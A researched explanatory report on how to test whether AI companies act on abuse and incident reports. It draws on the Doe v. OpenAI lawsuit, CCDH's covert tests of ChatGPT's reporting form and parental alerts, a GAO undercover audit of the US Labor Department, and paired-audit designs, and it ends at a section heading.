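# Testing whether AI companies act on reports of abuse and incidents

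## How AI companies take in reports of misuse, and what they promise

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish forms, email addresses and policies for reporting abuse of their chatbots and image generators. A report may concern a harmful answer, a security flaw or a person who uses the product to hurt someone else. The company usually promises to review the report, but it does so internally, and the sender often learns only that the report arrived.

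Regulators and researchers have begun to use covert tests to check whether companies keep their promises about handling reports. A tester sends a report as an ordinary user or victim would, without saying it is a test, and records what the company does. Few people have tried this on AI companies so far, and most of the experience comes from testing social media platforms and government complaint offices. A tester first needs to know what the company has promised to do with a report and which of its steps an outsider can see.

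### Doe v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in San Francisco shows how little someone who reports misuse may see. A woman using the name Jane Doe filed the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 9 April 2026. Her account, as presented by her lawyers at Edelson, consists of allegations.

Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of clinical-looking psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She says OpenAI's automated systems had already flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account a day later and apologised to him.

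On 13 November 2025, Doe wrote to OpenAI's trust-and-safety and support addresses. She named the man, gave his email address, described the reports, asked for a permanent ban and offered further documents. The next day, she received a reply from the support address, signed with a first name only. The writer called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and told her that OpenAI was "carefully reviewing the information provided".

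Doe alleges that she never heard from the company again and that it did nothing. She could not see the man's account, so her evidence that he kept using it is what he sent her. She alleges that on 31 December he had ChatGPT encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts. The criminal court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

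Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the suspension took place on 8 April, when the company first learned of the situation. This is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe describes from November. The support desk may have answered her without passing the report on, or OpenAI may have been referring to the man's release, which the court also ordered on 8 April. The two articles do not establish which explanation is correct.

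On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. In her request for the emergency order, *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe had also asked the court to make OpenAI check that he had opened no new accounts. OpenAI objected that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate his right to free speech, according to *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), an account of the hearing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The claim that OpenAI mishandled the November notice remains unproven.

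### Four kinds of report

Doe was reporting somebody else's private use of a chatbot. AI companies also receive other kinds of report, and their channels suit some better than others:

- A user flags an output. The harmful answer is on the user's own screen, and the company can look up the conversation.
- A third party reports another person's misuse. The reporter may have no account and usually cannot see the chats. The company has to match a name or an email address to an account and then decide whether to open private conversations.
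- A researcher reports a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm.
- A business customer reports an incident in a service that it runs on the company's model. It will usually go through the support contact in its contract, so the promise it relies on may sit in a private document.

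A company can handle one kind of report well and another badly, so testing the button under a ChatGPT answer would reveal very little about how OpenAI treats a letter like Doe's. Legal deadlines may also apply for business customers, since some laws require companies to report serious incidents to an authority.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI offers a long list of routes. As OpenAI explains in its help pages, a ChatGPT user reports an answer by tapping the thumbs-down icon, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Shared links, advertisements and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build, each have their own menu. ChatGPT Sites have no reporting option inside the product. Anyone who opens a shared chat can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

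All of these routes assume that the reporter can see the content. For someone in Doe's position, the general web form is the obvious choice. On that form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for web addresses "where available", but a victim will rarely have one for a stalker's private chat. OpenAI tells reporters they "should receive a communication indicating your report has been received". If it acts on the report, it will notify the owner of the content, but it doesn't promise to notify the reporter.

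OpenAI describes its review of reports only in general terms. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes "a combination of automated systems and a trained team of experts" that reviews reports. For users in the European Union, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* adds that review follows the law and company policy and "may result in content removal, restriction, or other appropriate action".

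Two national pages, both from OpenAI, set a target of 10 business days for finishing reviews. *UK Online Safety Act* applies it to reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex reports. Under the UK page, OpenAI will follow up "only if we need more information or have additional information to share". *The Australian Online Safety Act* makes a firmer promise to "acknowledge and review" what people send. But the Australian page's form is for complaints that OpenAI itself is breaking the Australian act or misusing automated moderation, so a tester could not fairly apply its terms to a report about a stalker.

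Companies also change the wording of their promises, so testers need to save a dated copy of each promise on the day they send the report. One copy of OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* directs people who want to appeal a penalty to the trust-and-safety email address or to support, while a copy from August 2026 directs them to a form. Both copies describe an appeal for the person whose account or content OpenAI acted against.

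Other developers divide the work differently:

- Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, takes reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others. For users in the EU, Anthropic names the chat tool on its support page as the "single point of contact".
- Google runs a Vulnerability Reward Program for its AI products. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack there but accepts only three, and sends reports of harmful content to separate channels.
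- Meta and X, the social network in the same group as the chatbot developer xAI, have forms for intimate images posted without consent. Those forms deal with posts. They can reach an image made with Meta AI or xAI's Grok once somebody posts it, but they do not fit a complaint about a private chat.
- Character.AI hosts chatbot characters that its users create, so a report there may concern a character, one of its replies or the person who built it.

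OpenAI's commitments apply only to OpenAI, so a comparison that includes Meta AI, Grok or Character.AI needs each company's wording on the kind of report in question. If a company makes no promise, that is worth recording too.

### The handling chain

A report passes through seven stages, called the handling chain, which starts when a person looks for a form and ends when she hears the outcome. For each stage, the table shows who can see what and gives an example of a statement that a tester could mark true or false.

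| Stage | What an outsider can see | What only the company can see | Example of a statement to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel found | Whether a form exists, how many steps lead to it, whether it needs an account | How many people give up on the way | A person without an account can reach a suitable form from the help page |
| Report accepted | Required fields, error messages, a confirmation screen | Filters that discard reports after submission | The form accepts a report without a web address |
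| Acknowledged | Whether a message arrives, when, and its wording | Whether a person or a program wrote it | A message arrives within 24 hours |
| Recorded | A case number, if the company gives one | The entry, its category, its priority and the team that holds it | A second message quoting the case number gets an answer about the same case |
| Reviewed | Questions or replies that refer to details in the report | Who opened the report and what they checked | A reply mentions a fact that appears only in the report |
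| Acted on | A dead link, a missing page, further activity by the reported account | Warnings and limits on a private account | The reported shared link stops working within 10 business days |
| Outcome told to the reporter | A message that gives the decision | A decision that nobody sent out | The reporter receives a message stating what the company decided |

Doe says her report got through the first three stages. She found an address, her message arrived, and somebody answered within a day. She could not tell what happened after that, because she had no case number and the reply did not show that anyone had looked at the man's account.

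The sixth stage gave her trouble even when OpenAI did act. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed on 9 April, alleges that OpenAI had still not suspended the man's access, but OpenAI says it did so on 8 April. If that date is right, the suspension was a silent action, meaning one taken without telling the reporter, and the person with the strongest interest in it did not know. Silent actions are a standing problem for testers, who may see no change and wrongly report that the company did nothing.

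Testers can reduce the problem by reporting something public, such as a shared chat, or by controlling the reported account themselves so they receive any warning sent to it. The middle stages are harder to observe. A court can make a company disclose some of them, as Judge Kahn did when he ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs.

Published statistics are a limited guide to how companies handle reports from the public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports that the company sent in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Many may begin with OpenAI's own scanning, since its EU transparency report for 2024 describes classifiers that check uploaded images and video and pass suspected abuse material to a human moderator. The total does not show how many reports from the public anyone reviewed.

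### Turning a promise into a statement that can be scored

If a company promises only that "we review reports", no reporter can tell whether it has broken that promise. To score the promise, a tester has to restate it to specify the kind of report, the channel, the event that should follow, the time allowed and the evidence that will count. The general form is "if a tester sends a report of kind K through channel C at time t, then event E happens by time t + d, and the tester can observe E."

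OpenAI's promise to acknowledge reports is almost specific enough to test. The tester submits a report through the web form and can see whether the acknowledgement message arrives, but the promise sets no time limit (d). The tester may choose 24 hours, but the write-up has to present that limit as the tester's own. A longer limit, such as 30 days, is less informative but much harder for the company to dispute.

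The 10-day aim is harder to score, although it looks more precise. One late review does not break an aim, so a tester would need many reports to assess it. A bigger problem is that OpenAI promises a reply only if it needs or has more information, so a reporter who has heard nothing by the eleventh day cannot tell whether a moderator closed the case on day three or nobody opened it. Removal of the reported content would be good evidence of a review, although an automated system could have removed it. If the content stayed up, that would not show whether anyone had reviewed it, since a reviewer may have judged it acceptable.

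OpenAI promises to notify the content owner only if it takes the content down. Testers who own the reported content can therefore check the promise whenever a takedown happens, and if no notice arrives, the company has broken it.

A tester should mark each of a company's statements as kept, broken or undetermined. Counting undetermined statements as broken would overstate the company's failures, and leaving them out of the write-up would hide how little the company discloses.

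The reply to Doe would mostly fall into the third group. Her lawyers quote the words about careful review and, in their opening summary, a promise of "appropriate action". A reporter cannot observe the review, and the promise of appropriate action leaves the company free to decide that no action was appropriate. Doe could have checked whether OpenAI met a deadline for telling her its decision, but the passages her lawyers quote don't include one.

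### Whether people can find the form

The first stage is the easiest to test, because the tester does not have to send anything. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked the reporting menus and web forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. On 19 May, a US law began requiring them to offer a way to report intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

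By the deadline, Indicator had found some reporting mechanism on every platform except Apple's App Store, whose menu for reporting an app had a "pornography" option but nothing specific to fake intimate images. For five of the 16, Indicator found no link that worked for someone who was not logged in, although two of those companies said they would open one on 19 May. Bluesky placed the option under "Adult content" and appeared to require a profile. Snapchat's in-app menus had no choice for deepfakes. TikTok offered the option in a web form but not in its app.

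Indicator checked the platforms' reporting menus but did not submit reports, so a platform with an excellent form would have done well even if nobody handled the reports. The check may also have made the forms seem easier to find than they are for victims, since its reviewers knew what they were looking for. A victim may begin with a search engine, and Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the page.

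The method can be applied to AI companies with little change, and three of the firms in the sample, Google, Meta and X, belong to groups that also build AI models. The starting point has to change with the kind of report. A tester flagging an output would start in the chat window, while one reporting a case like Doe's would start at a search engine, without an account.

### What the forms ask for

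Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, to design FLARE-AI, a common form that could send one report to several recipients. Four of the systems were run for AI developers, and the rest by incident databases, security bodies and similar organisations. The four developer channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Scope | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
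|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to victims who fear retaliation and to testers, who have to decide whose name goes on the form. Reporting without signing in differs from reporting anonymously. OpenAI lets people report a shared chat while logged out, but its general form is listed in this comparison as not allowing anonymous reports.

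The channels vary just as much in what they accept. Three of the four developer channels take only vulnerability reports, and the fourth, OpenAI's Report Content form, is built for complaints like Doe's. Even among the AI researchers the team spoke to, many did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which one applied to a particular flaw.

The number of required fields ranges from four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to between 18 and 20 at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A short form is quicker to finish, but it may leave out what the company needs in order to act. Developers said they need the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the person's location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A company may therefore fail to act on a report because its form didn't include a field for the information it needed.

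The survey found a serious gap in guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who means to report it, so a form that invites attachments without guidance can lead a reporter to commit an offence. Of the 12 systems, the comparison credits only the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, with giving such guidance, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

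Like Indicator's check, the comparison rests on what organisations publish. It leaves open what any of them did with a report after accepting it.

### When the law sets the promise

For some reports, the law sets out what companies must do. The EU's Digital Services Act does this in two places. Article 16 applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. These services must give anyone an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. If the reporter leaves contact details, the service must confirm receipt without undue delay. It must then tell the reporter its decision, also without undue delay, and explain how to challenge it.

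Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' content to the public. They must offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Someone who submitted a notice can use it if the platform refuses to act, and the platform may not rely only on automated systems to answer the complaint.

These duties are useful to a tester because they let the reporter see the third and seventh stages of the handling chain. However, "undue delay" has no numerical time limit. The duties also apply only to illegal content, so they don't cover lawful breaches of a company's usage policy.

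It is less clear which AI services these rules cover. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", the first time it had classified an AI chatbot this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The decision was based on a figure of 159.1 million (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and OpenAI has since published a figure of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features, covering the six months to 30 September. As of early December 2026, the company still has time to comply with the stricter rules. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027.

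The designation concerns search, while Articles 16 and 20 address hosting services and online platforms, so the designation does not by itself make those articles apply to everything ChatGPT does. A shared chat or a public GPT looks much like hosted content, and perhaps like platform content. It is less clear that a private answer counts as either, because the model composes it and only one person sees it. OpenAI runs a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16", so a tester can hold the company to that article for reports that fit the form, without first settling how ChatGPT should be classified.

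Anthropic calculated that it had "well below" 45 million EU users in the six months to 31 October 2025. That keeps it out of the top tier, but the duty in Article 16 has no user threshold, and Article 20 exempts only small companies.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act is much narrower but sets a deadline. A covered platform must remove an intimate image, including a deepfake, published without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act, as the FTC (2026) announced that day.

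The FTC's guidance goes further than the 48-hour limit. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the agency advises platforms to give each request an identifying number and to tell people that the content has been removed "or if not, why". A platform that followed this advice would let the reporter see the fourth and seventh stages. A test should score the limit and the guidance separately, because only the limit is law. The 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request, so a tester who leaves out a required element has not tested the deadline.

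A covered platform is one that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, or that makes nonconsensual intimate images available as a regular part of its business. Social networks clearly qualify, and the second part of the definition may reach apps that exist to produce fake nudes. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because if it creates an image and shows it only to the user who asked, it is not obvious that anyone has published anything. Character.AI is also hard to classify, because its users create the characters but its model writes the replies. The FTC sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Character.AI. The letters show where the agency looked first, but they do not determine who is covered.

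Neither law would have helped Doe much, because she sued in California over written reports that a man emailed, and the American act deals with intimate images.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, criticized the 48-hour rule, telling Indicator that short deadlines, heavy fines and immunity for good-faith removals push platforms to take down whatever anyone reports. She worries about the effect on trans people, political speech, and sex workers whose images are consensual. If a test sent only valid requests and counted removals within 48 hours, a platform that deletes everything reported would get a perfect score. A fair test would also have to check what happens to lawful content.

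## Mystery-shopper tests: sending covert reports and watching what happens

Shops hire mystery shoppers to pose as customers and rate the service, and someone testing a reporting channel does much the same. An advocacy group tried this on OpenAI's reporting form in 2025. American auditors ran a much more thorough test in 2008 and 2009, when they sent invented wage complaints to the Department of Labor and answered the phone as the employers.

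### The steps, in order

1. Choose a promise, and restate it as an event with a time limit.
2. Write a persona. This is the invented person who sends the report, with a name, an age, a country, an email account and a reason for writing. The promise has to apply to that person, so a tester checking a duty under EU law needs a persona in the EU.
3. Send the reports. Each should contain a detail that appears in no other, so that the tester can match a reply to the report it answers.
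4. Keep a log. The tester notes when each report went out, by which route and in what words, and saves the confirmation screen. She then checks the inbox, the spam folder and the reported content at set times. Checks that find nothing go into the log too.
5. Stop on a fixed date. A reply that comes later belongs in the write-up as a late reply, but the score stays the same.
6. Score each report as kept, broken or undetermined.

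Before sending the first report, the tester should settle which company promise is being tested, when the test ends and how replies will be scored. A tester who picks the cut-off after seeing the replies can make almost any company look prompt or negligent. If nine out of ten replies arrive on the eighth day, a seven-day test will record almost no replies, while a ten-day test will show that the company responds, though slowly.

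### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, ran what appears to be the only published test of an AI company's reporting form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the researchers chose the web form that OpenAI directs users to in its article on the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 had also listed this form as one way to submit reports from outside the company.

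The persona was Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. The researchers used a VPN to make her account appear to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings, except that they opted out of having the conversations used to train future models. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately, each under "Violence and self-harm" and the matching subcategory. Then they monitored Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

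One reply came on 24 September, seven days after the reports. It did not indicate which of the 20 reports it answered, and it offered Mimi no next step or way to comment further. CCDH's write-up includes no response from OpenAI, and the company does not seem to have responded publicly to the findings since.

OpenAI now promises on its form to send "a communication" confirming receipt. If the form had the same wording in September 2025, OpenAI seems to have broken that promise in the 19 cases where CCDH received no email. But CCDH describes checking only the email inbox, and OpenAI could argue that an on-screen confirmation is also a communication.

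The way CCDH sent the reports makes the result harder to interpret. All 20 came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so a support desk might reasonably have merged them into a single case and answered once. It might also have answered one report and lost the rest. The reply did not identify a report, so it fits both explanations equally well. Sending the reports from several personas on different days would have made it easier to tell which happened.

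The result would also be hard to use as evidence of a breach of EU law. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act covers only illegal content, and CCDH selected the answers because they were harmful. An answer can be dangerous for a 13-year-old without being illegal. On its page for EU users, OpenAI now says more loosely that it aims to respond to queries "in a timely and proportionate manner", which gives testers no deadline to check responses against.

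The two-week wait seems fair. It happens to match OpenAI's 10-day target for the UK, although that target would not have covered an Irish account.

CCDH also writes that OpenAI "fails to act", but its evidence doesn't establish this. The reported answers were in a private chat, where an outsider could not see anything removed, and OpenAI may have acted without saying so. The test does show that a child who reported 20 dangerous answers would have received one uninformative email in two weeks and had little reason to report another.

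No later test of an AI company's reporting form seems to have appeared. A repeat from Dublin would now interest both the European Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that the two have supervised ChatGPT together since the Commission designated it in August 2026. The extra obligations include assessing risks to minors.

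### Testing a promise to alert a parent

Testers have paid more attention to a related promise. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to a teenager's, and it tells them they will receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". In August 2026 it said it was adding notifications about eating disorders. OpenAI's systems look for signs that a teenager may come to harm, without anyone filing a report, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. The big advantage for testers over a reporting form is that they can hold both accounts and see what each one receives.

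CCDH, which renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm in 2026, ran this kind of test for its report *Safety Not Found*, published that November. Brinsa describes the set-up in a blog post from the same month, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers created four pairs of accounts, one pair each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. Every teen account gave the user's age as 13. The researchers linked each pair and waited at least a day. Between 13 and 16 October, they asked the same 30 questions on each teen account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

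The British and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent later received a second warning, which said that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although CCDH went on looking for emails and alerts in the app for five days or more once the last question had been asked. No parent was notified about eating disorders. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings, and objected that testers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

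Alerting two of four parents is a poor record for a safety feature, but CCDH's description made it sound worse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the group's release, the group said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". CCDH may have been counting conversations, since there were only three alerts for 120 opening questions. Counting parents seems better, because a parent who has received one warning knows to check on their child and does not need another for each question that follows.

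The same problem affects an earlier test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) emphasizes the total number of alerts, but the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports a more useful result. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts, even when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

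OpenAI disputed this, saying that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*, Axios). If so, the promise being tested did not yet apply to the testers' personas. CCDH paused for at least a day, which addresses that objection, and two of its four parents still heard nothing.

CCDH's result also counts against the institute's explanation. Researchers had set up the British and Irish accounts for the test, and alerts still arrived within minutes, so alerts don't always require a long history. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, or the linking delay may explain why the institute received no alerts.

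The results of these tests also depend on how long the tester waits. In an earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. A tester who stopped checking after one day would have recorded those alerts as missing. A day is a long time for a parent to wait, so a good score sheet would record separately whether an alert came and how long it took.

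### The Wage and Hour Division test

The fullest model for this kind of work comes from labour enforcement. Kutz and Meyer (2009), in *Department Of Labor*, told Congress how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had tested the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. The division enforces federal rules on the minimum wage, overtime and child labour. It often handles a small complaint, such as a missed paycheck, through a "conciliation", in which a staff member phones the employer, explains the law and asks for payment.

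GAO's investigators invented ten businesses with underpaid or endangered workers and complained about them to the division's district offices around the country. They also had undercover addresses and phone numbers for the employers. When the division called an employer, a different GAO investigator answered and followed a script based on what real employers had done. Some employers refused to pay, some agreed and then did not pay, and one claimed to be bankrupt. At the end, the investigators looked up their own complaints in the division's database.

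The division investigated one of the ten cases properly.

| Complaint | What the division did | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-cleaning clerk, Alabama: no last paycheck | Called the employer, who refused; never told the clerk | Nothing |
| Meat packer, California: children on heavy machinery | No investigative work in four months | Nothing |
| Siding installers, California: no last paycheck (two complaints) | Linked the complaints, opened an investigation, visited the address | Recorded |
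| Laundromat clerk, California: below minimum wage | Reached the employer after five weeks; he agreed to pay but did not | "Agreed to pay" |
| Convenience-store clerk, Florida: no last paycheck | Left seven messages unanswered | Nothing |
| Dishwasher, Florida: no overtime pay | Quoted a wait of 8 to 10 months, then ignored four calls | Nothing |
| Janitor, Maryland: below minimum wage | Took the complaint, lost track of it, later left the employer one message | Nothing |
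| House painter, Texas: no last paycheck | Accepted a promise to pay without proof | "Agreed to pay" |
| Lawn mower, Texas: below minimum wage | Rejected the complaint after a check that never took place | Recorded |
| Receptionist, Virginia: below minimum wage | Accepted the employer's refusal | Recorded |

The house painter's employer told the division's investigator that he would pay. The investigator asked him to fax proof, but he sent none, and the investigator closed the case as "agreed to pay" without following up. Three weeks later the painter called to say he still had no money, so the investigator called the employer again. The employer asked what would happen if he didn't pay, and the investigator told him "there is no penalty". He then refused to pay, and the division told the painter that he could take private legal action.

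To the painter, the office seemed to have tried and failed, since he got through to someone who called his employer twice. Only the GAO investigator playing the employer knew that the division had not pursued the missing fax and had told him he could ignore the demand without consequence. Only the database showed that the division had left the entry at "agreed to pay" after both sides had told it otherwise, so it continued to count an unpaid worker's case as a success.

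The case of the worker who mowed lawns is more troubling, because his complaint received what looked like a careful answer. The investigator told him that federal law didn't apply because his employer's revenue was below the threshold of $500,000 a year. The worker had already said that his boss put the revenue at $1.5 million, but the investigator said he had obtained the real figure from an Internal Revenue Service database.

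GAO knew this was untrue because it had invented the company, which had never filed a tax return. Officials at the division then confirmed that their staff had no access to tax databases, and the case file showed no contact with the tax agency. GAO referred the matter to the department's inspector general. A tester who saw only what the worker was told would have recorded a decision with a specific reason and probably scored the complaint as reviewed and answered. A fluent reply is weak evidence of a review, and at least as weak when a company can generate replies automatically.

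Judging an office only by its replies can also make it look worse than it is. In the case that GAO counted as a success, the siding installers never received their money, and the division eventually closed the case. But its staff had noticed that two complaints concerned the same business and combined them. They kept working on the case after the employer claimed bankruptcy, and when he stopped returning calls, they went to the address, which was false.

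### What the division's own records left out

The same investigation included an ordinary audit. GAO drew a random sample of 115 conciliations from the division's database for the 2007 fiscal year and judged about 5 percent inadequate. In a sample of 115 fuller investigations, it judged about 19 percent inadequate. Anyone who saw only those figures would think the division did a fairly good job.

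Part of the gap comes from the undercover cases themselves. There were only ten, the offices involved handled only 13 percent of the division's cases, and GAO had scripted several employers to be difficult. The failure rate of nine in ten therefore can't be used to estimate how often the division failed real workers.

But the samples were also seriously flawed, because GAO could draw them only from complaints that had been entered in the database. Half of its own complaints were missing. The division's southeast region, which accounted for 57 percent of recorded conciliations, had a policy of leaving out unsuccessful ones. Kutz and Meyer concluded that the real failure rate for conciliations was probably higher than their estimate. They also found that staff often handled a complaint well once it had been entered and assigned to an investigator. The weak point was recording, the fourth stage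 of the handling chain, which a complainant cannot see.

An AI company's statistics on user reports could have the same defect. If a filter discards a report before anyone logs it, the report appears neither in the total nor among the failures. A tester who knows how many reports they sent could discover that some are missing, if someone with access to the records is willing to check.

The findings were specific enough for the department to act on. GAO's *Department of Labor* (2009), a follow-up report that summer, recommended that the division record all complaints and conciliation work, whether or not the employer paid. The division rewrote its handbook and trained its staff in the new rules in November 2009. It also gave its offices access to bankruptcy court records so they could check employers' excuses, and by August 2013 it had hired or selected about 350 new investigators. GAO marked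 these recommendations as implemented. It reports no second round of invented complaints, so it is unclear how much the division's handling of complaints improved.

### Counting calls

GAO also tested the intake more simply, without a false employer or a database, by recording what happened when its investigators called. Of 115 calls made directly to field offices, 87, or 76 percent, went straight to voicemail. Two calls by the convenience-store clerk during business hours reached a message saying the office was closed. At one office, a recorded message about the law ended with 23 seconds of silence before callers could leave a complaint, so many people would have assumed the line was dead.

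At least two offices had no voice mailbox on their main number. Another told the caller that it accepted complaints only by post or fax. Some offices deliberately used voicemail to screen calls, so reaching voicemail did not always mean that the office was short of staff. Either way, someone with a few minutes to call during a shift would have had much the same difficulty getting through.

A tester would need few resources to do the same with AI companies. She could record how often a form returns an error, a support chat ends without a case number, or the published address rejects a message. These counts would show whether a report is likely to reach review, but they wouldn't measure the quality of that review.

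### When watching from outside is enough

The basic design is enough when the promised event reaches the persona or happens in public, as with an acknowledgement, a case number, a decision by a stated deadline or the removal of a shared link. A tester needs fewer reports when the promise is firmer. If a company says that everyone who files a report will receive a confirmation, one properly sent report that gets no confirmation shows that the company broke its promise. If a company commits to notifying parents in "limited high-risk situations", every case can be disputed, so the tester has to say in advance which situations should count.

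A tester who controls both sides of a report can see more of what happens, as GAO did and as CCDH did in its second test. Someone investigating an AI company can also control both the reporting and the reported account, but she cannot take GAO's last step of looking herself up in the company's records. That requires an authority that can demand the records or a company that agrees to help.

The design is much weaker at explaining why something went wrong. A faulty form or a spam filter might have blocked Mimi's 19 unanswered reports. OpenAI might have merged them as duplicates or left them in a queue, or a reviewer might have read each one and closed it under a rule that no reply was necessary. These problems need different fixes, but Mimi can't tell from the lack of a reply which one occurred.

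GAO could explain much of what it found, mostly because it also interviewed staff and read case files. District directors said they lacked the people to pursue employers who refused to pay. One office had a 13-month backlog. Staff at another had to drop a conciliation after three unanswered calls to the employer, and several offices did not allow site visits for such cases. The undercover calls had shown only the effects of these rules.

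CCDH had no company staff to interview, and its four pairs of accounts cannot show why the American and Canadian parents heard nothing. Each country had only one pair, so the cause could have been the country, a reviewer's judgement that day, or chance. To test whether the country mattered, CCDH would have needed many pairs of accounts that were alike in everything else.

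## Paired audits: sending matched reports through different routes

A paired audit is designed to show why a company handles some reports better than others. The tester sends many pairs of reports that differ in only one feature, such as the form used to submit them. If the company consistently handles one version better, that feature is the likely reason.

A single removal rate is harder to interpret than a paired comparison. In an EU test in late 2025, social platforms removed 60.6 percent of the posts that monitors reported as hate speech (Szczepanski, *Online Hate Moderation*, 2026). The platforms may have neglected the other reports, or they may have been right to leave those posts up. In an earlier round, Facebook disagreed with the monitors on 15.5 percent of the reported posts (European Commission, *Countering illegal hate speech online*, 2022).

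Comparing matched reports avoids much of this argument. If a company removes a post reported by a charity but keeps an identical post reported by a member of the public, at least one of those decisions is wrong, whether or not such posts should be removed.

### Which features to vary

Six features seem worth testing at an AI company:

| Feature | One report | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Menu inside the product | General web form |
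| Sender's standing | Private person | Charity or university |
| Language | English | Maltese |
| Country | Persona in Ireland | Persona in Romania |
| Severity | Chat that insults someone | Chat that threatens her |
| Legal duty | Message cites company policy | Message also cites a law |

Results from social platforms suggest that several of these factors matter, although few testers have isolated them. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, reports that in one set of 2020 tests, platforms assessed 98 percent of the reports sent from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2 percent of those from Romania. Local groups reported different posts in different languages, so the country itself may not be the cause.

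Language probably has an effect of its own. INACH (2026), a network of groups that work against online hate, found that in the 2025 test platforms removed nothing that monitors reported in Maltese, even when the monitors supplied a translation. A matched test would report the same sentence in Maltese and in English.

Unlike the other features, severity should affect how a company handles a report. In 2022, platforms removed 69.6 percent of reported posts that called for murder or violence and 59.1 percent of those that used defamatory words or pictures about a group. That gap is acceptable, but it would be a problem if it arose between two people reporting the same post.

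### The Michigan audit of X

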